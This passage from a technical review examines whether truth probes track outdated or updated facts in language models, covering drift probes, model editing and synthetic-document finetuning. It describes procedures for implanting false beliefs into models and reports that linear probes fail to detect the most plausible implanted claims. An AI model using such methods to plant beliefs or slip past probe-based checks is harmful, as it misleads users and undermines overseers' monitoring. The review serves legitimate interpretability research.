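However, they removed a different direction from the one the probe had learned. It was the difference between the average activations for stale recalls and for stable-correct answers, using only questions about heads of government. These two groups differ in whether the answer is right as much as in whether the fact has changed. The result doesn't show whether the models use whatever the probe detects.

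Adding the direction had a larger effect, but the intervention was very strong because the team added a vector as long as the average activation. The score for the outdated name fell in all five models tested. The current holder's score rose by 0.03 to 0.72 in four of them and by 4.04 in Gemma-2-9B. The current holders took office after the cutoff, so the models can't have learned from the training text that they held the post, although they may have linked some of them to it as deputies or candidates. Similar shifts occurred with answers that weren't outdated, and the researchers conclude that the direction reflects competition between possible holders rather than staleness specifically.

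*When and How Long?* (2026) reports a related result on calendar arithmetic. A probe recovered the day of the year from a model's activations, but removing the probe's direction didn't change the model's answers. Removing a different four-dimensional part of the activations at the same layer made performance collapse. If dates work this way, a removal that changes nothing shows only that the model doesn't depend on that direction. The model might still use the same information in another form.

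### What a forecast could achieve

Suppose a probe has no information about any particular change and only estimates how likely one was. If a share $q$ of posts of a certain type change hands each year, the chance that a given post has changed hands within $m$ years of the cutoff is $1-(1-q)^m$. Suppose also that a test has equal numbers of questions about coaches and owners, spread evenly over four years, with invented rates of $q = 40\%$ for coaches and $q = 5\%$ for owners.

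| Years since the cutoff | Coaches who have changed | Owners who have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 10% |
| 3 | 78% | 14% |
| 4 | 87% | 19% |

A probe that used only the year would reach an AUROC of 0.63 on this test, and one that used only the type of post would reach 0.79. One that used both would reach 0.86, within the range of the real drift probes, without storing the name of any coach or owner.

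Models represent how changeable a fact is. In *MULAN*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) collected facts from 35 relations, some changeable, such as a player's team, and others permanent, such as a person's place of birth. They trained linear probes on the last-layer activations of six models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on relations not in the training set. The probes distinguished changeable facts from permanent ones with 74% to 89% accuracy. A classifier given only the words of the sentence templates reached 60% to 64%, so wording explains only part of this result.

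Fierro and colleagues also checked whether the probes were just detecting rare subjects. In one group of facts about similarly well-known subjects, the probes were about 85% to 95% accurate, while guessing from frequency would have given 46%. The probes could also distinguish changeable facts from permanent facts with several correct answers, which a model might treat alike because changeable facts often have several correct answers over time. The probes did this without information about whether any particular fact had changed.

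Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, had already turned changeability into a forecast. They trained a separate language model to predict how long a fact would last, using the durations of past facts. If $m$ is the time since the question-answering system was trained and $d$ is the fact's duration, they adjusted the system's confidence $C$ in an answer as follows:

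$$C_{\text{new}} = C \times P(d \ge m)$$

A system trained on 2018 answers should lose more confidence by 2021 in an answer about a sports team than in one about a capital city. In a test set of 322 questions, 157 had new answers by 2021. Adjusting for this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.27 to 0.13 for one system, T5. The adjustment mostly corrected the general level of confidence and did not help rank right answers above wrong ones, as T5's AUROC for that ranking was 0.77 before and after.

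Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 the same questions, and it declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. It seems to have recognised that the questions were about things that can change, but it was much less able to tell which answers had actually changed.

A question's wording can be enough to show that its answer may change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a small text classifier on questions in seven languages, labelled by whether the answer can change. It reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.64 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of flagged cases that were correct. The classifier did not use the activations of the models that would answer the questions. Some of its success may come from recognizing the style of generated questions, because they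 added 1,449 of these to the permanent class only. They also found that the uncertainty of 11 models on 400 of the questions correlated only weakly with whether the answers can change, at 0.17 to 0.35.

Elbadry and colleagues did not report a classifier based only on the question's text, so it's unclear how much of the drift probe's score of 0.83 to 0.95 requires access to activations. The study used only four relations, and a text classifier could easily learn how quickly each one changes.

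Length of tenure could improve a forecast further, because a president in the last year of a final term is more likely to have left two years later than one who has just taken office. To use this, a model has to represent when the holder started. Ammar Khodja and colleagues found that models can roughly place a fact in time, and they suspect that training text mentions the first and last years in which a fact held more often than the years between. If so, models may store start dates particularly well.

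Together, these studies make forecasting by far the most likely explanation for the drift probe's success. The probe's labels come from 2026, but it can learn from them only which kinds of facts tend to change.

### When the model learned the fact

Another possible clue is how long ago the model learned something. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probe distinguished early from late fine-tuning with about 90% accuracy. To test how well this signal lasts, they followed the six stages of training with another 30 rounds on all the data mixed together. The probe still distinguished the first stage from the last with about 63% accuracy, although the model had now seen both sets equally recently. They also fine-tuned the model to state which of two stages an unfamiliar alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time.

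Information about training order is of limited use for finding outdated facts. Main training usually mixes documents from many years, so a model may see an article from 2015 in the last week of training. A fact's position along the direction also depends on how much training it receives. When the team trained one stage for 15 rounds instead of 5, its activations moved further towards the "recent" end, so a famous old fact could look more recent than an obscure new one.

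The signal also depends mostly on a fact's subject rather than on the individual fact. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every alias in both training stages but asked different questions about it in each. A probe identified which stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and after mixed training it did no better than chance. To detect that an office has a new holder, a monitor would need to distinguish older from newer facts about the same subject.

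Even a perfect record of when the model learned each fact wouldn't show which facts had expired. A model may have learned early on that Paris is in France, which is still true. The time of learning could be more useful after a developer updates a model with new text in date order, because the model would then have learned the new answers after the old ones, but none of these studies tested this.

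### Separating knowledge from a forecast

A better test would compare facts that were equally likely to change. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2024) present a suitable benchmark in *ChroKnowledge*. For eight types of Wikidata relation, it has 8,330 facts that changed between 2010 and 2023 and 8,302 that could have changed but did not. They used it to test models' answers, not their activations. Because the data end in 2023, a researcher would have to use a model with an early training cutoff or extend the dataset.

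The test could work like this:

1. Pair each fact that changed after the cutoff with one that did not. Both should concern the same type of post, with holders who started in the same year and terms that end at similar times.
2. Ask about the same year for both, and use only years after the cutoff.
3. Train the drift probe on other facts, and train a classifier on the text of the same questions as a baseline.
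4. Divide the changes into those that the training text might have foreshadowed, such as an announced retirement, and those that it could not, such as a sudden death.

Within these pairs, the year and the type of post no longer help. The possible explanations then predict different results:

| What the probe uses | AUROC for foreshadowed changes | AUROC for sudden changes |
|---|---|---|
| Type of post, year or length of tenure | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
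| The model's information about this particular holder | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Training text from after the assumed cutoff | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

The last row is a real possibility, given the partial cutoffs that Pęzik and colleagues found. If some later articles got into the training text, a model could have learned about a change that the dataset labels as unknowable. Elbadry and colleagues have a category for correct answers about such changes, but don't report how many there were. A researcher could check those answers first, and move the cutoff to a later date if the model names many people who took office after it.

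Llama-2 would be the easiest of the six models to test this way, because the matching would discard many answers and Llama-2's early cutoff gives it 1,219 classified answers to drifted questions. Qwen-2.5 and the two Gemma models have about 260 each.

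## Does writing a new fact into the weights move the truth direction?

Changing a model's weights can move a claim from one side of the truth direction to the other. After a model trains on thousands of documents that assert a false claim, a standard truth probe often scores that claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. Researchers have mostly studied implanted falsehoods like these, and the direct evidence covers only them. We can still only infer what happens when an update replaces an outdated claim with a true one.

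An update can change a probe's score in two ways. Suppose that a claim has activation $x$ before the update and $x'$ after it, and that the best truth direction is $\theta$ before and $\theta'$ after. Leaving out the offset, the score before the logistic function changes by

$$\theta'^\top x' - \theta^\top x = \underbrace{\theta^\top (x'-x)}_{\text{the claim moves}} + \underbrace{(\theta'-\theta)^\top x'}_{\text{the direction moves}}$$

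A new probe trained on the updated model measures the claim's movement and any movement of the truth direction together, so measuring the claim's movement alone requires a probe from before the update.

### Editing selected weights

Model editing changes a small part of the weights so that the model gives a different answer about one fact. ROME and MEMIT, two influential methods, treat part of a layer as a lookup table. A weight matrix $W$ receives a vector $k$, the key, which represents the subject. It returns a vector $v = Wk$, the value, which carries information about that subject. To change the UK prime minister from Sunak to Starmer, an editor would take four steps:

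1. Find a layer whose output at the subject's last token strongly affects the answer.
2. Record the key $k$ at that token.
3. Search for a value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Starmer".
4. Change $W$ so that $k$ produces $v^*$, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The simplest way to do the last step is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying by $k$ gives $W_{\text{new}}k = v^*$, as intended. For any other key $k'$, the output shifts by $(v^* - Wk)$ times the overlap $k^\top k' / k^\top k$. If the key for the chancellor had an overlap of 0.3, its value would shift 30% as far as the prime minister's. ROME reduces such side effects by taking into account the keys that ordinary text produces. MEMIT makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit, a later method, multiplies the change $\Delta$ by a matrix $P$ chosen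 so that $PK_0 = 0$, where the columns of $K_0$ are keys from a large sample of reference text. Then $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$, so the values for those keys stay the same.

None of these steps refers to truth. The search for $v^*$ finds whatever makes the model produce the word "Starmer", and the model might do so without representing the new claim as true. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edited models often completed the original sentence with the new answer but failed when asked to judge whether the new claim was true or false. For example, one edit made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, and the study then asked the edited model whether the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false.

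The old answer can also survive an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT write an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and later layers attend to it so much that they stop retrieving the original fact. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) measured how much each layer supported the old and new answers after successful edits. Support for the old answer fell in the middle layers, while most of the support for the new one came from attention in the middle-to-late layers. A truth probe's score for an edited claim could therefore depend heavily on which layer the probe reads.

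An edited claim's truth score could also depend on the prompt. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes edited models that give the new answer to an ordinary question but revert to the old one when the prompt is designed to bring it out. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a prefix called MEMENTO reduced the signal that an edit writes by 64% in Llama 3 and by 82% to 87% in two older models. Support for the original answer then returned in the later layers. These studies tracked support for particular answers rather than truth scores, but they make it doubtful that an edited claim would score as consistently as one learned in the model's main training.

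### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) puts no restriction on which facts or wordings the update reaches. It continues the model's training on documents written as though a chosen claim were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this procedure:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
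2. Have a language model plan news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents set in that world, then write and revise them. The main runs used 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long.
3. Put the same tag at the start of every document, and don't train the model to predict the tag. This makes the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Add 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text.

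These documents mention the claim, rely on it and draw conclusions from it, so the model has to do more than produce one answer word to predict them well. Under Ravfogel and colleagues' co-occurrence account, such a claim should move to the true side, because the model memorizes the new attribute and sees it alongside other statements that agree with it.

### How firmly the claims took hold

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They chose claims from four classes that conflict to different degrees with what the model had already learned.

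| Class | Number | Example of an implanted claim |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

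The researchers compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence facts and edited those into the model's weights.

In some tests, the researchers checked whether a model would use an implanted claim without being asked about it. For the egregious claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain temperature safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and SDF models usually gave answers consistent with the implanted claims, though less often for egregious ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not give answers consistent with the claims.

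The researchers also challenged the claims by telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false, asking it to find errors in text that supported the claim, or having another model argue against the claim over four turns. SDF models kept most of their claims, apart from some egregious ones, while prompted models often gave theirs up. In the Kansas case, the SDF model still said after the finetuning warning that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models correctly answered that voters had rejected it. Even when given longer to reason and told to think critically, a Qwen3-32B model with implanted claims rarely changed its position within a chain of reasoning.

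AlphaEdit may have done badly partly because the claims didn't suit it. It links one subject to one short answer, but the Kansas claim involved an amendment, a result, a margin and a series of consequences. Short edits left out the context that connects these facts, and long ones made the key less distinct. Using more rewordings of each fact did not reliably help. A change of office-holder, such as a new UK prime minister, fits the format much better, so these results could understate how well direct editing would work in that case.

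In a related experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims. When asked, the model could easily identify the documents as false, but training on them still changed its answers. The researchers did not report truth scores for this experiment. If the scores changed in the same way, the truth direction would reflect what the training text repeated, even when that text came with a warning not to believe it.

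### Standard truth probes on implanted claims

The main probing experiment used logistic regression on the last-token activation at layer 35 of the updated Llama model. The training set contained 200 true and false items made from DBpedia14, a dataset of descriptions sorted into 14 categories. For example, an item that describes Líneas Aéreas La Urraca as a Colombian airline is true if it ends with the choice "company" and false if it ends with "plant". The probes also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements.

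Slocum and colleagues then gave the model multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim. They paired every question with the implanted answer and with the original one, and counted how often the probe scored the implanted answer as true and the original as false. With both prompting and SDF, the probe often did this for every class of claim except the egregious one. They do not claim the same effect for AlphaEdit.

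The change in the original answer's score is the most relevant result for stale claims. Apart from the post-cutoff cases, the original answers were facts the model could have learned in its main training, and SDF still moved them to the false side. The researchers trained the probe on the updated model, so the shift can't be explained by an old probe that had stopped working, and the claims had moved relative to ordinary true and false statements.

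But the prompting result shows that a high truth score doesn't guarantee that the model firmly believes a claim. A false system prompt reversed the probe's scores without changing the weights, and the same models often abandoned the claim when challenged. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* makes a similar objection to earlier tests of implanted beliefs. It argues that putting a false fact in the system prompt doesn't produce belief in the sense that matters, so it counts against a test if prompting can pass it.

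The probe's training items suggest one reason why prompting did so well. A reader can tell from the description in the item that La Urraca is a company, without having heard of the airline. The probe could therefore have learned partly to detect whether an answer agrees with the preceding text, which would include a false system prompt. Its success on Marks and Tegmark's statements, which come with no description, shows that it detects more than this. Training the same probe only on facts that the model has to recall would help to separate agreement with the text from whatever else it detects.

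Adding the warning about finetuning lowered the probe's scores more for prompted claims than for SDF claims, in line with the models' answers. The implanted claims also scored lower when the researchers applied the probe to chat replies instead of multiple-choice answers. However, the probe was less reliable on chat replies, since it gave many false ones high scores even on the unmodified model.

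### Adversarial probes

A standard probe tests whether an implanted claim resembles ordinary true statements. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether any linear probe could tell implanted falsehoods from true claims, even by using some other feature. They used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model, and included 20 facts they had not implanted in the dataset. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on layer-15 activations for the other 59 and tested it on the one left out.

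The training labels followed the real world, so for the cake claim, a statement giving 450°F was labeled false even though the model had trained on thousands of documents asserting it. The probe could therefore use any feature that such falsehoods shared, including traces of the original fact or of the documents' style. The implanted true facts made style less useful, because they came from the same kind of documents but were labeled true.

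The adversarial probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but only two of the five false events from before the cutoff and none of those from after it. Probes trained without the implanted true facts did better on events from before the cutoff, probably because they could use any trace of synthetic documents as a sign of falsehood, but they still missed all the post-cutoff claims.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that linear probes cannot distinguish the most plausible implanted claims from genuine knowledge. The fixed-weights argument already predicts this for the post-cutoff claims, since neither the original training text nor the synthetic documents report the true outcome. The probes' failure to catch these claims is therefore weak evidence that the model holds them especially firmly. Claims about events before the cutoff are a better test, since the model could have learned what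 really happened.

The probe's detecting an implanted falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it either. To see what the probe was using, the researchers split a difference-of-means version of it into features with a sparse autoencoder. Some features responded to false statements or conspiracy theories, some to hypothetical scenarios, and others to ordinary or conventional things. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web pages do, so the probe may have recognized the implanted falsehoods partly because the documents presented them as surprising.

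### Replacing a stale claim with a true one

A real update differs from these experiments in that the new claim is true and can be compatible with the original facts. Most of the implanted claims contradicted the original facts regardless of date. For example, Kansas voters could not have both approved and rejected the amendment in August 2022. But news that Starmer replaced Sunak in 2024 doesn't contradict anything a model learned about 2023.

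An edit that replaces "Sunak" with "Starmer" for the office as a whole overwrites one value of $h(t)$ without specifying when the new value starts. Documents about the 2024 election can include that date and the fact that Sunak held the office until then.

If each update worked as designed, a truth probe should give these scores in August 2024:

| Sentence | Before the update | After documents reporting the change | After an undated edit |
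|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak is the prime minister | High | Low | Low |
| Starmer is the prime minister | Low | High | High |
| Sunak was the prime minister in May 2023 | High | High | Possibly low |
| Starmer was the prime minister in May 2023 | Low | Low | Possibly high |

None of the studies here tested these predictions. The dated sentences would show whether an update had added a new holder or overwritten the earlier ones.

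The 20 true facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted are the closest case to a truthful update. The adversarial probes classified them accurately, so training on synthetic documents doesn't by itself make a true claim look false. But the study doesn't present these facts as replacements for outdated answers, so they don't show what happens to an outdated claim when a model is trained on its replacement.

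The post-cutoff results could also make real updates look easier than they are. Slocum and colleagues chose real events that tended to be surprising and implanted versions in which they had not happened, which the unmodified model already favoured. A truthful update would have to implant the surprising version, and plausibility matters. The probability that the unmodified model gave to a false answer predicted how well SDF would implant it, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures.

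Some research tests editing on facts that have really changed, but it measures only the model's answers. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) includes a benchmark of such changes. In its hardest test, the model describes the subject before choosing between the old answer and the new one, so that related memories can bring back the old answer. Scoring both answers with a truth probe when the model chooses would show whether the old claim regains its high score.

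### Does the direction itself move?

Training on false claims can also affect how a model represents unrelated statements. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* trained difference-of-means probes on Llama 3 models and scored 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", before and after finetuning. These are the average scores for the 8B model:

| Finetuning data | True statements | False statements | Gap |
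|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking advice | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic that varies by place | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The gap also shrank when the author trained new probes after finetuning, so the old direction's poor fit can't be the whole explanation. The old and new directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8, or less than 37 degrees apart, which is very close in a space with thousands of dimensions. The direction turned somewhat, and true and false statements also became harder to separate along it.

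The post attributes this to the false content, but the maths problems reduced the gap by 0.13, nearly as much as the average of 0.15 for the false facts. In the 8B model, the reduction also grew with the number of false documents, from 40,000 on baking to 80,000 on arithmetic. A change in the kind of text, or more training on one subject, might explain much of the effect. The post lacks a control using synthetic documents about true facts, which would also be the closest match to a real update.

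Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that training on synthetic documents made models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, an effect they call reality drift. The documents in their main experiments described hidden behaviours, such as a preference for promoting the model itself, and mentioned invented companies and people. After training, the models also became more willing to treat unrelated fictional things as real. The probability Qwen3-14B gave that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%.

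Nutter and colleagues also found the damage with truth probes, which they trained on unrelated factual statements and applied to statements that something exists. In Qwen3-14B, the average gap between scores for real and made-up things fell from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points, mostly because the average for real things dropped from 76% to 60%. The average for made-up things rose from 45% to 50%. Probes fitted to the original model were also worse at separating real from fictional things in the updated model, with AUROC falling from 0.84 to 0.65. In Llama 3.3 70B, it fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, so the size of the problem varies a lot between models.

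The method of training matters as well. Developers usually apply SDF to a model that has already learned to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the update $\Delta_{\text{SDF}}$ on the earlier base model and added it to the finished one:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta_{\text{SDF}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights, not a probe's direction. This "grafting" implanted the target beliefs with about the same strength and kept the probe gap in Qwen3-14B at 18.6 points. Tagging the documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, also removed much of the drift in the models' answers but weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach.

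Reality drift could affect claims about new subjects. Suppose a developer updates a model with news from 2024 that never mentions Tarnwick Robotics, the imaginary company in Leeds. If the model becomes more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real, the claims that place Tarnwick in Leeds and in Bristol could both score higher. An old probe would then need retesting even on facts that the update did not cover.

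### Teaching a model to accept tagged facts

SDF requires a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any fact inside a special tag as something it already knows. They placed a false fact in the tag, followed it with a synthetic document that assumed the fact was true, and trained the model to predict the document. After repeating this for many facts, they put new ones in the tag. The weights encoded how to treat tagged facts, but the new facts were only in the prompt.

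A response counted as belief only if it relied on the fact and did not cite the tag or prompt as its source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate for new facts rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag, raised the rate further on some tests. But the tests measured the same behaviour that was rewarded, so a higher rate might only mean that the model had learned to stop mentioning the tag.

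To look for disbelief that the answers didn't reveal, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation $h_\ell$ in a middle layer is pushing the model towards:

$$\text{word scores} = U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ converts the activation into the form used at the final layer, and $U$ turns the result into a score for every token. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. These are the averages over layers 16 to 28, measured just after the model had processed the tagged fact:

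| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| SDF on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained on tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained on tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

The model trained on tagged facts showed almost no sign of treating the false ones as false. Training also reduced the signal outside the tag. For false statements placed directly in the system prompt, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to 0.31–0.34 in the trained ones, so some of the drop reflects a general change in how the models process such statements. Before reinforcement learning, the count failed to predict which facts the model would keep defending when challenged (AUROC 0.47). Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.79.

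The method worked less well for events after the cutoff. On every behavioural test, models trained on tagged facts did worse than models trained on documents about the specific event. The tagged-fact models tended to attribute these facts to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the models lacked prior knowledge of the events. A newly true claim would usually concern an event of this kind.

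The lens is also less informative for such claims because it detects signs that the model is rejecting a fact, and a model with no information about an event has little reason to reject it. A low count could mean that the model has accepted the claim or that it has nothing to compare it with. A truth probe might help distinguish these cases, but Sutradhar and Roger did not train one. Slocum and colleagues' results with false system prompts suggest that many tagged facts would score as true.

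## Does the truth direction follow a document that states the new fact?

A truth probe's score for a claim usually changes when the prompt supports or contradicts that claim. An article reporting that Keir Starmer has become prime minister should therefore raise the score of "Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister", even in a model whose training text ends in December 2023. This is consistent with the fixed-weights argument, which covers only prompts without later news. But random letters, role-play and repeated questions can also change truth scores, so a high score after an article doesn't show that the model represents the news as true.

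The evidence is indirect. Researchers have scored science facts, descriptions of pictures, trivia answers and claims made in role-play, but none of these studies placed a report of a real post-cutoff change before an outdated claim.

### How premises change a score

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe's score for one sentence depends on the sentences before it. Each prompt contains a premise, such as "December is during the winter for New York", and a hypothesis, such as the claim that New York's days are shortest in December. The team affirmed or denied a sentence by adding that it is "correct" or "incorrect". The probe reads the activation at the full stop after that word.

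The experiments used two kinds of material. The first is school science questions with supporting facts, which a model may already have stored. In the second, the premise and hypothesis both describe a picture the model can't see, so it can judge them only from the text. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo 7B before and after instruction tuning. The team trained each probe in two ways, on hypotheses alone and on hypotheses that followed an affirmed premise.

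Write $p(h)$ for the score of a hypothesis on its own, and $p(h;q^+)$ and $p(h;q^-)$ for its score after an affirmed and a denied premise. The premise effect is $PE = p(h;q^+) - p(h)$. Four error scores express other changes as multiples of it:

$$E_1 = \frac{|p(h;\tilde q)-p(h)|}{|PE|}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{|p(h;q')-p(h)|}{|PE|}$$

$$E_3 = \max\Big\{\frac{p(h;q^-)-p(h)}{PE},\,0\Big\}, \qquad E_4 = \frac{|p(h;q^-)-p(h;q^+)|}{|PE|}$$

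Here $\tilde q$ is a premise with its letters replaced at random, and $q'$ is an unrelated sentence. Neither should affect the hypothesis, so $E_1$ and $E_2$ should be zero. $E_3$ is zero if the model treats what the text states as true, because denying a supporting premise should not make the hypothesis more likely. $E_4$ is zero if the model relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true and ignores whether the text affirms or denies it.

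Suppose the Starmer claim scores 0.2 alone, 0.6 after a sentence affirming that Labour won the July 2024 election, 0.3 after a sentence denying it, and 0.4 after random letters. With these invented numbers, $PE = 0.4$, $E_1 = 0.5$, $E_3 = 0.25$ and $E_4 = 0.75$. The score mostly follows what the added sentence says, but half of the affirming sentence's apparent effect could come from adding any text at all.

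These are the average scores that logistic regression gave for Llama 2 7B, at the layer where each probe was most accurate:

| Material and training | Supported, premise affirmed | Supported, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed | Contradicted, premise denied | $E_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, hypotheses alone | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| Science, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
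| Pictures, hypotheses alone | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Pictures, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

In the science material, the supported hypotheses are also true in the world, so stored knowledge explains part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.24. Changing the premise from affirmed to denied shows the effect of the text more clearly. This change lowered the score of supported hypotheses by 0.19 and raised that of contradicted ones by 0.17.

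On the picture data, a probe trained on hypotheses alone hardly responded when the premise was denied. A supported description scored 0.67 after an affirmed premise and 0.71 after a denied one. This is partly due to a known flaw in the dataset, where the wording of a hypothesis often gives away its label. But the probe may also respond to whether earlier text mentions something similar, even if that text rejects it. If so, an article stating that Sunak is no longer prime minister might barely lower the score of the claim that he is.

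An $E_1$ near 1 means that random letters moved the score about as much, on average, as a real premise did. Training the probe on hypotheses with premises roughly halved $E_1$. On the science material, Schouten and colleagues found no layer of Llama 2 7B where a probe beat chance but was unaffected by the premises, so a researcher could not pick a layer that reflects only stored knowledge.

Instruction tuning also made scores in the later layers of OLMo 7B depend more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. The tuned model may be more likely to represent statements in a prompt as true, even when they contradict its stored knowledge. Most deployed assistants have also been instruction-tuned.

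Finally, the team tested whether the model uses the truth direction when it draws a conclusion from a premise. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, they moved the activations of an affirmed premise towards "false" and then scored the hypothesis along the same direction. Hypotheses that the premise supported became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and those it contradicted became more probable. If later tokens had only copied the change, both kinds would have become less probable. The model therefore seems to use the direction for some of the inference, but the effect is small enough that it may use other mechanisms too.

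### Rotation and length

Text in the prompt can also change the direction that separates true from false. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this separately for each statement. They told a model to write a completion that supported the statement or one that refuted it, and saved the activation just before the first word. Subtracting the activation for the false completion from the one for the true completion gives the statement's truth vector, $v$. They computed it without a relevant passage in the prompt ($v_{\text{nc}}$) and with one ($v_{\text{c}}$), and compared the two:

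$$\gamma = \arccos\frac{v_{\text{c}}\cdot v_{\text{nc}}}{\|v_{\text{c}}\|\,\|v_{\text{nc}}\|}, \qquad r = \frac{\|v_{\text{c}}\|^2}{\|v_{\text{nc}}\|^2}$$

The angle $\gamma$ measures how far the vector turned. A ratio $r$ above 1 means the passage pushed the true and false activations further apart. Because the formula squares the lengths, $r = 1.20$ means the vector is about 10% longer.

In all four models, the vectors with and without a passage were nearly at right angles in the early layers. This fits the finding of Poulis and colleagues that early layers mostly capture surface features of the text. The angle then shrank but never reached zero. In Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, it began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and was smallest between layers 20 and 25. After its minimum,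 the angle mostly levelled off, but for passages that conflicted with stored knowledge it rose again in every model except SmolLM3.

Conflicting passages rotated the vector more than supporting ones did. The table gives final-layer results for both. "Extra rotation" is the angle with the relevant passage minus the angle with irrelevant text. Five kinds of irrelevant text were used, ranging from random characters to passages about other statements.

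| Model | Extra rotation, supporting | Extra rotation, conflicting | $r$, supporting | $r$, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −10° to 2° | 13° to 22° | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0° to 5° | 12° to 17° | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B | −9° to −1° | −1° to 9° | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −3° to 2° | 2° to 5° | 1.16 | 1.26 |

Across all the datasets, relevant text tended to turn the vector more than irrelevant text did in the two larger models. In the two smaller models, relevant text mainly lengthened the vector. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that larger models have more dimensions for keeping different contexts apart. But the four models came from four different developers, so size is only one of several possible explanations.

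Rotation matters for a probe trained on statements without any passage. If the probe's direction lines up with $v_{\text{nc}}$, the gap it measures between true and false shrinks or grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{r}\,\cos\gamma$$

With $r = 1.20$ and a hypothetical angle of 60 degrees, this is $1.10 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. The vector is longer, but the old probe detects only about half the original separation. If the angle exceeded 90 degrees, the probe would rank the false version above the true one.

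The measured angles probably overstate how much a shared truth direction turns. Each angle comes from a single statement, so it partly reflects that statement's wording, and the two activations also differ in which answer the model is about to write. Some passages may not have conflicted with facts the models had stored, because the passages were written to contradict GPT-4's knowledge and the models in this study are smaller. The angle was also only weakly related to how much a passage changed the models' probabilities for "True" and "False".

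### Faithful to the document or right about the world

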